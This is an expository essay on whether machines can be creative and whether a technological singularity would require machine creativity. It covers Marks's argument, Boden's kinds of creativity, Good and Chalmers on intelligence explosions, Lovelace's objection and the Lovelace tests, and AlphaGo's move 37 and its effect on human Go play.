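# Whether machines can be creative, and whether a singularity would need them to be

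## What creativity means and how it enters the argument for a singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines repeatedly design machines more intelligent than themselves, until human ability falls so far behind that nobody can predict what follows. This process of AI systems developing better AI systems is called recursive self-improvement. If it speeds up and soon leaves people far behind, it amounts to an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits the term "singularity" to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who introduced it in 1983, and notes that people also use it loosely for any technological change that keeps getting faster. The debate about creativity concerns only the version that self-improving AI would drive.

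Some critics hold that this process could never get going. Robert J. Marks, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Baylor University, argued so in 2019 in an article for the website Mind Matters, *Pursuit of the AI Singularity Is Modern Alchemy*. Isaac Newton, he points out, wrote over a million words on alchemy, and Marks thinks that the able programmers who expect a singularity are deluding themselves in much the same way. Laid out in steps, his argument runs:

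1. A singularity needs AI that writes better AI, which writes better AI in turn.
2. Writing better AI takes creativity.
3. Computers cannot be creative.
4. So there will be no singularity.

Step 4 follows from the other three, and step 1 is close to true by definition, so the argument rests on steps 2 and 3. Step 2, the necessity premise, is that AI could not improve itself without new ideas of the right kind. Step 3, the incapacity premise, is that machines cannot produce such ideas. The achievements and limits of particular programs are relevant to both premises.

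Marks spends most of his effort on the incapacity premise. He would call a computer creative if it did something that nobody had programmed it to do, an idea that goes back to Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark about Charles Babbage's planned computing machine. Software writes the code behind a page of Google results, but Marks finds no creativity in that code beyond what is in the software that wrote it. A program trained on Bach writes music that mimics Bach, but he would call it creative if it produced something like Wagner or Stravinsky. He doesn't count surprise as creativity. Programs often surprise the people who wrote them, and a Google search may surprise someone with the fact that a group of ferrets is called a "business".

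He gives the necessity premise much less support. He says that a program can write a better program only if the programmer tells it what to do, and that attempts to build AI that writes better AI had so far failed. He also cites authorities, including Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who wrote that machines will augment human creativity while the human drive to create stays central. Citing Nadella hardly helps the argument, because he did not say that a machine cannot create.

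### What counts as creative

Most psychologists who define creativity say that a creative thing is both new and valuable, though some say "useful", "effective" or "appropriate to the task" instead of "valuable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) traces this "standard definition", on a common reading, to Immanuel Kant, who observed that there can be original nonsense. A random string of letters, for example, may be new, but nobody would call it creative.

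Philosophers have questioned the value condition, mostly with gruesome examples such as a new instrument of torture, which can be ingenious without being good. Paisley Livingston answers that a creative thing need only be an effective means to its intended end, whatever one thinks of the end. That weaker condition is enough for the argument about a singularity. A new way of training AI has value in this sense if it produces a more capable system, even if more capable AI is not a good thing.

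Others add conditions. Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist who wrote about computers and creativity for decades, says in *Creativity in a Nutshell* that a creative idea must be surprising as well as new and valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that two philosophers, Maria Kronfeldner and Berys Gaut, require spontaneity, meaning that a creator cannot follow an exact plan that fixes the outcome and the means in advance. It is not clear that this rules out computers, even though they run algorithms. Gaut objects to an algorithm because it lets the person who follows it know the result in advance, and the programmers Marks describes did not have that knowledge, since their own programs surprised them.

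"New" is also ambiguous. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, without having read *Macbeth*, where Shakespeare made the same comparison. Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, so far as anyone knows, no one has had it before. Everything historically new is also new to its maker, so the psychological kind is more basic. She also cautions, in a point that matters for machines, that the girl's remark would impress us less if an adult had been talking about related things and had supplied one or two parts of the comparison.

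The two premises involve different kinds of newness. A program that came up with a well-known training method that was not in its data would count against the incapacity premise, but it would not advance AI. To take AI beyond what people have already built, a machine would need ideas that are new in history, or at least new to the field.

Boden's best-known distinction is between three ways of arriving at a new idea.

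Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Margaret Boden's example is the cartoons that showed Ken Livingstone, then Mayor of London, as a newt. Everyone was familiar with both the mayor and newts, and the joke worked because of links between the two, including his famed fondness for newts.

Exploratory creativity means finding something new within an accepted style or set of rules. Boden compares it to a country drive in which a motorist who has always kept to the motorway turns off onto a small road and comes upon a pretty village. The village was on the map all along, but the motorist had never noticed it.

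Transformational creativity changes the rules that limit what people can create. Boden compares it to re-routing a motorway so that drivers can reach places they could not reach before. A well-known example from music is Arnold Schoenberg, who made a new kind of music possible by dropping the rule that a piece must begin and end in the same key.

In a 2004 book, Boden called it trivially easy for a program to combine ideas, and "relatively easy" for one to alter its own rules at random and produce forms that nobody had imagined. She thought the hard part was telling which results were any good. For that, a program would need something like our knowledge and values, stated clearly enough for a machine to apply. In her examples of programs that evolve pictures, a person still chose the best ones in each generation. A program could do the choosing too where the standard of success was clear,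 as in finding leaks in oil pipelines. If she is right, AI research may suit machines better than painting does, because a test score often shows whether a change to an AI system helped.

In *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) sorted methods for getting scientific ideas out of language models (neural networks trained to predict text) by Boden's three kinds of creativity. They place most of the methods at the combinational or exploratory level and call transformational creativity "still elusive". But they assign the levels largely from how each method works, and they acknowledge that these are tendencies, not guaranteed results, so the survey is weaker evidence about what the models can do than it may seem.

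An argument like Marks's is valid only if "creativity" means the same thing in both premises, and Boden's distinction helps to check whether it does. Marks's standard for machines is close to transformational creativity, since a program that knows only Bach would have to break the rules of its own style to come up with Stravinsky. But perhaps most improvements to AI come from combining known techniques or from searching among the possible settings of one technique. In that case, even if machines never transform anything and better AI takes creativity of some sort, the conclusion would not follow.

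People can similarly shift between three things they call creative: a product, such as a design; the process of making it; and the agent, here the designer. The standard definition concerns the product. Several philosophers think this is not enough and defend an agency condition, under which only something that acts, and in most versions acts intentionally, can be creative. A snowflake may be new and beautiful, but it does not meet this condition because no one made it.

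Marks uses "creativity" in two senses. His claim that a program can write a better program only on a programmer's instructions is about what machines can produce, but his claim that the programmer would then be the source of the creativity is about who deserves the credit. A machine-written program that improved on its predecessor would be just as much of an improvement if a human being deserved all the credit. Crediting the programmer would help Marks's case only if the programmer had to supply a new idea at every round, because then the process could never run without people.

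### Where Good and Chalmers assume invention

Marks wants to block an argument made by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and an intelligence explosion would follow. Good concluded that people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

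Good's argument assumes invention from the start, because it supposes a machine that surpasses people in all intellectual activities, and having new ideas is one of them. The argument is about what would follow if such a machine existed. It gives no reason to think that a machine could be inventive, and Good knew that machines of his day were not. He wrote in the 1965 paper, as quoted in organism.earth's collection, that the machine has the advantage in routine calculation "and man has the advantage in imagination".

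He had considered an objection much like Marks's three years before. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) conceded that programs had not yet produced much original thought and might never do so. Machines might translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, he thought, but most of the work would look uninspired by the standards of gifted people. If machines had such a ceiling, the main hope of an explosion in the sciences would lie in specially bred men and women. So Good more or less took the necessity premise for granted. But he guessed that there was no ceiling, calling this "odds on". He also guessed in the same essay that all this would happen in 1978, and that error is a reason to doubt his odds.

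Chalmers rebuilt the argument in a form that makes the assumptions easier to see. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then needs three premises, each with the proviso that nothing, such as a war or a ban, gets in the way:

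1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

The third premise describes the explosion. The first AI+ system, AI₁, is more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, so it can create a system, AI₂, that is more intelligent than anything AI₀ could have created. AI₂ can then create AI₃, and so on. Every step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

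He also gives a version that avoids the disputed notion of intelligence. It uses any measurable ability G, such as programming ability, and G′, the highest level of G that a system can build into another system. If people can build a system with more G than they have, and G′ rises at least in proportion to G from then on, each generation multiplies G by at least some fixed factor δ greater than 1. After n generations, G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. With a gain of 10 percent per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

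The algebra is sound, but it relies on a system with a high G′ being able to invent designs better than its own, and it doesn't explain how the system would do so. Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption, and one way he thinks it could fail is that more intelligent systems need not be better designers. The objection from creativity is an example of this, since machines might get better at reasoning and calculation without getting better at thinking up new kinds of machine. In reply, Chalmers points to the difference between Alan Turing and an average human, which was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. But a critic like Marks would say that Turing stood out because of his creativity.

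Chalmers, however, measures intelligence wholly by a system's outputs. He says that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent. The same reasoning applies to creativity. If a machine's designs are good enough, critics cannot rule out an intelligence explosion by arguing that the machine is not truly creative.

### Three senses of "necessary"

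The necessity premise can make a stronger or a weaker claim, depending on what one takes "necessary" to mean.

On the strict reading, a machine cannot improve itself at all without creativity. Marks seems to intend this, since he says that a program can write a better one only under instruction. Even small counterexamples could refute a claim this strong. Good suggested that a machine might improve itself just by becoming larger, which takes more parts but no new idea. A defender could answer that adding parts is not what people mean by writing better AI, and the dispute would then depend on how much of the progress in AI has come from making systems bigger.

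On a milder reading, AI without creativity could improve itself, but more slowly than AI with it. An intelligence explosion has to accelerate, and a slow series of small gains might never do so, though it might if the machines are fast. Chalmers thinks that even a limited increase in intelligence, together with a large increase in speed, would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion. Reasoning alone can't tell us how much slower uncreative self-improvement would have to be before it stopped mattering.

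The remaining reading is about how long the process lasts. Machines could refine current methods without any creativity until those methods produced no further gains, and would then be stuck until somebody had a new idea. Chalmers describes a pattern of diminishing returns that illustrates this: a gain of 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. However many rounds the machines completed, they would end up only about 21 percent above where they started. He also describes the trap in spatial terms. A climber who only steps uphill may get stuck at the top of a low hill, even though there is a mountain across the valley. He doubts that this would hold machines back for long, partly because minds can vary in so many directions, and partly because designers can also "leap" to a promising region they see in the distance. But leaping is at least closely related to what Boden calls transformation,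 so a critic can fairly ask whether a machine could do it.

This last reading is probably closest to what skeptics inside the field now believe. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, says that "likely a number of breakthroughs" still separate present systems from ones that would direct their own improvement. Its wording leaves open whether people or machines would make those breakthroughs.

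### Four positions

Since one can accept or reject each premise separately, there are four positions to choose from.

A person who accepts both premises agrees with Marks, but what they should expect depends on what "necessary" means. If AI needs creativity to improve itself at all, it never will. If AI needs creativity only to keep improving, it will improve itself for a while and then stall, though it could still change the world a good deal before then.

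Someone may instead accept that self-improvement takes creativity but hold that machines can have it, as Good did in 1962. The question is then how creative a machine can be, because one that can write a decent tune could still be nowhere near creative enough to think of a new way to build minds.

One can also grant that machines cannot be creative but deny that this would prevent a singularity. People who hold a strict agency condition, for example, can insist that no program ever creates anything, in the full sense of the word, and still expect programs to produce better programs. This position has some appeal because, as Chalmers mentions, evolution produced human intelligence without any intelligence or foresight of its own.

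Finally, one can reject both premises. Creativity then gives no reason to doubt a singularity, but there may be other reasons. In *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, presents the skeptics' case without mentioning creativity, and names "data and compute bottlenecks" as the obstacle. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivational, because people, or the machines themselves, might decide not to build the next generation.

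## Lady Lovelace's objection and the test named after her

The idea that a computer does only what people tell it to do is older than computers. Charles Babbage designed his Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine, in the 1830s and never finished building it. Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer from Turin, published an article about it in French in 1842. Ada Lovelace translated the article and added notes, and both appeared in Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq* (1843).

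Much of what she wrote praises the machine. Babbage's earlier Difference Engine could only add, and someone had to work out the starting numbers for each table by hand. The Analytical Engine would read its instructions from punched cards, like those that controlled the patterns in a Jacquard loom, and could carry out any series of operations that a person could spell out. But Lovelace opens her last note, Note G, by warning against "exaggerated ideas" of its powers. She says people tend to overrate a remarkable new thing, and then to undervalue it once they discover their mistake. In the famous passage that follows, she writes that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", though it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She adds that it can follow a piece of mathematical analysis but cannot anticipate any mathematical truth.

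Later readers have taken this to mean both that a machine does only what it is told and that a machine can never surprise us. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because someone can know every step of a calculation without knowing the result.

In Note F, Lovelace says that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, and she thought it might reach results that people could never get in practice. She mentions the tables of the Moon's motion, where astronomers' values agreed exactly for only 101 of about 295 quantities. She also thought the engine might compose elaborate music, if someone could express the rules of harmony in a form it could use. Her objection was that this particular machine could only do what people instructed it to do. She did not claim that its results could never surprise anyone, or that no machine could ever originate anything.

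### Turing's replies

Alan Turing gave "Lady Lovelace's Objection" its name. Turing (1950) has several replies to it, which answer different claims.

Replying to the obedience claim as Lovelace made it, Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her words leave open whether someone could build a machine that learns. He added that the Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could mimic any other digital machine. So if any digital machine can originate things, the engine she was describing could too. But this argument gives no reason to think that any digital machine can originate things.

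Other critics put the objection differently and say that a machine can never do anything "really new". Turing asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", or the result of following well-known principles. His point was that if earlier instruction rules out originality in a machine, it rules it out in people too.

Turing answered the claim that machines can never surprise us by saying that they surprised him all the time, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. This is enough to answer the literal claim, but it is a little too easy, since people can also surprise themselves with a slip in their own arithmetic. His better point is that people believe the claim because of an assumption he thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to make, that a person who learns a fact sees all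 its consequences at once. That assumption is false. If it were true, there would be no merit in working out consequences, which is what a good deal of mathematics consists of.

Turing's discussion of learning machines is the most serious answer to the obedience claim. He proposed writing a program that imitates a child's mind rather than an adult's, then teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. The programmer would write the procedure for learning but not what the machine learned. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and Turing found it strange to say that such a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

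He saw a difficulty with this, because a machine's basic rules describe how it will react to anything that happens to it, so they never change, however much it learns. He answered that learning changes lesser, temporary rules, and he compared the basic ones to the Constitution of the United States. A critic can still insist that the machine obeys its basic rules, but that is a weak kind of obedience, because a constitution leaves open most of the laws passed under it.

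Turing also asked whether anyone could make a machine that responds to an idea by producing a whole theory, as some human minds do. The question matters for a singularity. A person can put an idea into a machine and get a response that soon dies away, like the sound of a struck piano string. Turing compared the kind of response he was asking about to a large enough atomic pile, where one incoming neutron can set off a disturbance that keeps growing. He did not claim to know whether such a machine was possible, and he called these comparisons "recitations tending to produce belief". He also admitted that he had taught a child machine of his own only a few things.

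### The Lovelace Test

In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci wanted a stricter standard than surprise. They also thought that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in typed conversation, rewards programmers for tricking the judges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test*, they called Turing's reply about surprise "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst. In their view, a computer does not originate anything when it does something unintended because its programmers were careless. The entry is more sympathetic to Turing, arguing that people originate something, in an ordinary sense, whenever they say a new sentence that suits the conversation, and that the three critics had not shown that a computer couldn't do the same.

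Their own test involves an artificial agent A, its human designer H, and an output o. As Bringsjord sets it out in *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, A passes if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. Output: A outputs o.
2. Repeatability: A produced o by processes that it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error.
3. No explanation: H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o.

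The output can be anything, such as a story or a mathematical proof. The repeatability condition excludes a wonderful line that a machine printed once because a part had failed. The no-explanation condition guards against carelessness like Turing's, since H may take as long as he or she likes, "within reason", to find an explanation.

It also matters that the designer is the one who has to do the explaining. Turing had written a small program that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies by watching it. Outsiders might never work out how it chose its replies, but Turing could have explained every one, so the program would fail the test.

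The definition does not require the output to be any good. Bringsjord's own example is a program that writes a stunning story, but a program that reliably produced inexplicable rubbish would also meet all three conditions. The test therefore needs the value condition from the standard definition of creativity.

Two of the test's authors had built a program that shows clearly what failing looks like. Bringsjord and Ferrucci's Brutus wrote stories of betrayal, including one about a student, Dave Striver, whose professor promises to sign his thesis and then refuses. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 7.3*, went through how the program produces a short version of this story:

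1. Brutus searches its stored data for two characters who fit a formal description of betrayal. It finds Striver and Professor Hart, because its authors wrote them to fit.
2. It carries out Hart's plan, which consists of a lie and a refusal to sign. The authors wrote both actions specifically for Hart.
3. It arranges the material by fixed rules: the setting, Dave's goal, Hart's promise, Hart's real intention, the refusal, and Dave's state afterwards. Further rules turn each item into sentences, and the story ends with "Dave was crushed."

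Brutus meets the output condition, and it meets the repeatability condition because it can write the story again on request. But it fails the test because its designers can explain what it wrote. Hart refuses to sign because of an entry in his plan, and Dave's misery comes last because a rule puts it there. Bringsjord would not object to this result. He told Brown Alumni Magazine, in *The End of Writers Block* (2007), that Brutus exposes the limits of computers, since everything it writes depends on what he and his colleagues programmed into it.

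Readers found Brutus much harder to judge from its stories alone. Wardrip-Fruin describes an online contest in which visitors tried to pick out the Brutus story from a set of five, the rest by human authors. Only 25 percent of 2,000 voters got it right, compared with the roughly 20 percent expected from guessing. At least for a program like Brutus, the Lovelace Test is a better way to determine who did the work than a vote by readers.

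### Originality or ignorance?

Neural networks are a harder case. A network has a very large number of adjustable settings, which training changes little by little until the outputs score well. The designers write the training procedure and choose the data, but nobody writes the settings.

Suppose a language model writes a good short story. It may not write the same one twice, because these models usually pick their words partly at random. But it can write others as good by the same process, which is enough for repeatability. Whether the model passes the test then depends on what counts as an explanation. The designers can explain how they trained the model, and with enough time they could repeat all the arithmetic behind each word. But they often can't say, in terms a person could follow, why the plot centers on a lost key rather than a letter.

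If tracing a program's arithmetic counts as explaining its output, no machine will pass the Lovelace test. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that anyone with the resources to build a system could, given time, explain its output, and that even for a learning system they could work out what data would lead to it. Requiring an explanation that a person could follow would let far too much pass. A network that keeps a car in its lane may be too hard for a person to understand, but nobody thinks that staying in lane is original. Wardrip-Fruin had a similar worry about Bringsjord and Ferrucci's earlier idea that a program seems more creative the harder it is to trace its output back to its initial data. Any statistical method would then look creative once it used enough data, because no human could do the sums.

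So the test does seem to measure the designers' ignorance. If researchers worked out how a network had found a proof, the network would go from passing to failing, although neither it nor the proof had changed. Most people would not call a poem unoriginal just because a neuroscientist had explained how the poet's brain produced it.

Bringsjord gave his best answer in a conversation with Robert Marks that Mind Matters published as *Thinking Machines?* (2020). He grants that neural networks are "black boxes" that their developers cannot explain, and that to this extent they meet one of his criteria. But he says the functions they learn are fairly simple and known to us. We know what staying in a lane amounts to, even if we don't know how a particular network does it, and he says the same of board games such as Go. Good fiction is different, because nobody has an algorithm for it. He would take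 notice if a machine produced a novel "of the right sort", once he had checked that nobody had stored any of the text in advance.

This deals with the car by adding the condition that people must not already know how to define success at the task. The condition makes things easier for language models. No one can write down the function that leads from a request to a good story, so a model that writes one is a real candidate. One would still have to ask whether the story is good and whether the model copied it from its training text, and copying is hard to check for in so much text. Those questions are about value and novelty, and the designers' ignorance has little to do with them.

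A more modest use of the test seems right to methodical skeptics and enthusiasts alike. Bringsjord says only that a system that passes should "at least provisionally" count as creative. If the designers cannot explain an output, that is some evidence that they did not put it there.

### Riedl's version

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, dropped the no-explanation condition. In his Lovelace 2.0 Test, a human evaluator chooses a type of thing, such as a story or a painting, and a set of constraints in ordinary language. The machine passes if the evaluator accepts that what it makes is of that type and meets every constraint. A referee can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. Riedl's example is a love story in which aliens carry off the boy, and the girl he loves saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The constraints are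 meant to make it hard to find a ready-made answer.

The test can also give a score. Each evaluator begins with one constraint and adds another in each round until the machine fails, and the score is the average number of rounds passed. If a machine passes three rounds with one evaluator, five with another and seven with a third, it scores 5. (Riedl's formula actually counts the round in which the machine fails, which would make the score 6, but this doesn't affect how machines compare.)

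This test does not depend on what the designers know, and it treats creativity as a matter of degree. But Riedl ignores artistic merit, requires only what an unskilled amateur could make, and sets no score at which a machine would count as intelligent. In 2014 he said that no existing story generator would pass, mostly because they needed people to describe the story's world beforehand. Language models now routinely handle requests like the one about the talking cat. That counts against the idea that a machine can write only the stories someone has prepared for it, but following a long list of instructions is still far from having an idea that is new to a field of research.

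### Whose idea is it?

Marks endorses the Lovelace Test but applies a different standard. In *Machines with Minds?*, an excerpt from his 2022 book, he quotes the three conditions in a note but says in the main text that a program would pass by doing "anything outside of what code was programmed to do". Whether a program has done that depends on how its task is described. If a language model's task is to predict text, everything it writes falls within the task, including a proof no one had found before. The same proof may fall well outside the task if the task is whatever the programmers had in mind. Marks would have to fix the description in advance before anyone could use his standard to judge a program.

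In the Mind Matters article on alchemy, he also claims that any creativity in a program's work comes from the programmer. This is plainly true of Brutus, since Bringsjord and Ferrucci wrote Hart's treachery themselves. But the programmer of a machine that learns is more like a teacher. Suppose a teacher shows a pupil the standard ways of proving theorems, and the pupil then proves something the teacher had tried and failed to prove. The teacher deserves some credit but is not the author of the proof, because she never had the idea. If teaching made her the author, her own teachers would have a claim too, and so would theirs. A programmer who could not have thought of what a trained system came up with is in much the same position.

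The comparison is imperfect because a teacher's pupil already has a mind, while programmers build the learner, decide what to reward it for and choose what it learns from. They are therefore responsible for much more than any teacher is. Still, making something that can have an idea is different from having the idea, which is why parents are not credited with their children's theorems.

A pupil also wants to solve the problem and understands that she has solved it. People who think a program has no aims or understanding may refuse to call it an author, but that would leave the proof without an author rather than make the programmer its author. If every idea in a language model's output came from a person, most of the credit would belong to the people who wrote its training text, very few of whom programmed it.

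## Move 37: AlphaGo's unexpected play

AlphaGo is probably the best-known program to have done something its makers would not have thought of. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, built it to play Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. In March 2016, it won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles.

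AlphaGo, playing black, made move 37 in the second game, on 10 March. It put a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to a white stone, which Go players call a shoulder hit. Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, called the move creative and unique, and Lee took an unusually long time to answer it. Another professional, An Younggil, found it "rare and intriguing", but he thought Lee's reply was exquisite and that control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame. Lee eventually resigned. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a web page about the program, calls the move "pivotal", though An's account makes it doubtful that one stone decided the game. Lee, quoted on the same page, said "Surely, AlphaGo is creative" and that until he saw this move he had thought of the program as merely a machine that calculated probabilities.

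After the match, Google reported that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. The figure is an estimate of how likely a person was to choose the move, not how good it was or how likely AlphaGo was to play it. A terrible blunder could have the same odds. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in game four, which won him that game. The estimate is rough because AlphaGo had learned to predict human moves from the games of strong amateurs on an internet server, who may not choose moves as top professionals do.

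### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015. AlphaGo reduced the search by using one neural network to pick out promising moves and another to judge positions without playing them to the end.

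The first, the policy network, gives every legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from games between people, until it could predict the human player's move 57 percent of the time. DeepMind then trained a copy of this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself and raising the probability of moves that led to wins. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games.

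The second, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different game the improved policy network played against itself.

A tree search combines the two. It runs a great many simulations, each with four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring moves through the continuations it has already examined, until it reaches a position at the edge of what it has explored.
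2. Expansion: the policy network gives each legal move in the new position a starting probability, called its prior.
3. Evaluation: the value network estimates the result from there. The program also plays the game out to the end with a faster and cruder method of picking moves, and takes the average of the two results.
4. Backup: the program adds this result to the running average for every move on the path that led there.

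The score that guides the selection step is

score = Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of a move so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the move's prior, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and T is the total number of tries for all moves in that position. The constant c sets how much the program explores. The second part of the score is a bonus that is larger for moves people would probably play and shrinks as the search keeps trying the same move. After the simulations, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

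An example with invented numbers shows how the search can end up choosing a very unlikely move. Suppose a standard move, A, has a prior of 0.5, and a strange one, B, has a prior of 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. The example ignores all other moves, sets c to 5, and counts a move as worth 0 until the search has tried it.

- At first the search tries only A, and the results average 0.05, which is a tiny advantage.
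- After 10,000 tries, A's bonus has shrunk to 0.025, for a score of 0.075. B's bonus has grown to 0.05, so A is still ahead.
- After about 18,700 tries, both scores are close to 0.068. B edges in front, and the search tries it for the first time.
- Suppose the result is 0.3, which means about a 65 percent chance of winning. B's score jumps to about 0.33, and the search goes on trying B for as long as the results stay near that level.
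- After 50,000 tries, B has had about 31,300 of them and A about 18,700, so the program plays B.

If B's first result had been −0.3, the search would have gone straight back to A. The prior affects how soon the search first tries a move, but after that the results matter much more.

Silver and colleagues took the priors from the network that imitated people, although its copy was the stronger player, because they found that the weaker network worked better inside the search. This was presumably because people consider a variety of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrates on a single best one. Human habits therefore shaped which moves the search tried first, at least in the version that beat Fan Hui, so he was only partly right when he wrote, for Google Arts & Culture, that AlphaGo's decisions are "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play". The freedom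 from tradition came from the value network, which had learned from the program's games against itself.

In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, a post on a personal blog, Bailey argues that AlphaGo must have learned the value of such a move by playing against itself, and that because this training involved a good deal of chance, it might never have tried moves of this kind or learned how good they were. If so, nobody's plan fixed the outcome in advance, and the move seems to meet even the spontaneity condition that some philosophers put on creativity.

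### Was the move creative?

Robert Marks thinks Move 37 wasn't creative. In his Mind Matters article, he says DeepMind trained AlphaGo to play Go and it played Go. He adds that the program isn't clever enough to explain the game, or to say whether it can climb stairs or play canasta.

He is right that surprise is different from creativity, but there is evidence that move 37 was good as well as surprising. AlphaGo played it because its search rated it above the moves a person would have expected, and the program was strong enough for its ratings to be informative. Even the 2015 version, running on a single machine, had won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. That record is only indirect evidence about move 37, since a strong player can win a game despite a mistake.

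Turing's reply about teaching also answers Marks's point about training. Lee's teachers trained him to play Go, and nobody would call his move 78 uncreative for that reason. The questions about stairs and canasta test how wide a system's abilities are, but a person who could only play Go might still play it creatively. Being narrow does make a system a poor candidate for starting a singularity, which is a separate objection.

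In a paper on insightful AI, the philosopher Marta Halina asks whether this kind of search resembles human insight. Like a person thinking ahead, AlphaGo tries out moves without playing them and drops the ones that turn out badly. It can also judge a position without playing it out, somewhat as an experienced player can. One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as playing the position out many times with the improved policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation. Silver and colleagues say that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than the chess computer Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov, and they think this is "perhaps closer to how humans play". But people often describe an insight as suddenly seeing a problem in a new way, and nothing in the search corresponds to that. AlphaGo represented the board in the same way before and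 after it found the move, and B in the example won by accumulating good results.

Move 37 best fits the exploratory kind among Boden's three kinds of creativity. The move had always been legal, but players had not thought it worth making, much as her motorist had never noticed the village on the map. AlphaGo could not change the rules of Go, for example by proposing a larger board or a different way of scoring. Its policy network could give probabilities only to legal moves, and its only objective was to win under the existing rules.

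Schoenberg had to give up a rule that governed his own composing, whereas AlphaGo had no rule against shoulder hits on the fifth line. It had a low prior for move 37, which enough searching overcomes. Comparing the two has some merit if the conventions of good play count as rules and one looks only at the effect on human players. Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui as saying that the move "goes against all conventional teaching".

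Move 37 is good evidence against the claim that machines can only give back what people put into them, but it gives little reason to think that they can come up with a new framework. Success in Go is also unusually easy to measure. Every game has a winner, and a program can determine who won without human help, so AlphaGo could learn from millions of its own attempts. How far the same method could help a machine improve AI depends on how much of that work can be scored as clearly.

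### What human players learned from machines

If AlphaGo's unusual moves were good only because a computer could calculate their consequences, people would have little to learn from them. Fan Hui said that losing to the program made him a better player, and his world ranking reportedly rose from 633rd to around 300th within months. One player's ranking proves very little, but there is also evidence from professional players as a group.

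In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. To measure quality, they compared the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the move that KataGo, a later superhuman Go program, rated best in the same position. To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the records. The earlier that move came, the more novel they counted the game.

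The quality of play had changed relatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Novelty had been declining, as expected when there are ever more old games to repeat, but it jumped too. New moves also got better. Before 2016, a new move was on average about 0.6 percentage points worse for the chance of winning than other moves by similar players at the same stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was only about 0.1 points.

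Memorising the programs' moves is unlikely to fully explain the players' improvement. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, where memorising an answer is practically impossible because 99 percent of games have left all precedent behind by move 21. The trend also hardly changed when they added 600,000 computer moves to the records, dated just before AlphaGo's victory so that copying a computer's opening would no longer count as novel. The study compares the years before and after an event without a control group of professionals who lacked access to the new programs, so it cannot prove that AI caused the change. But it is hard to think of anything else in Go in 2016 and 2017 that would explain so abrupt a break.

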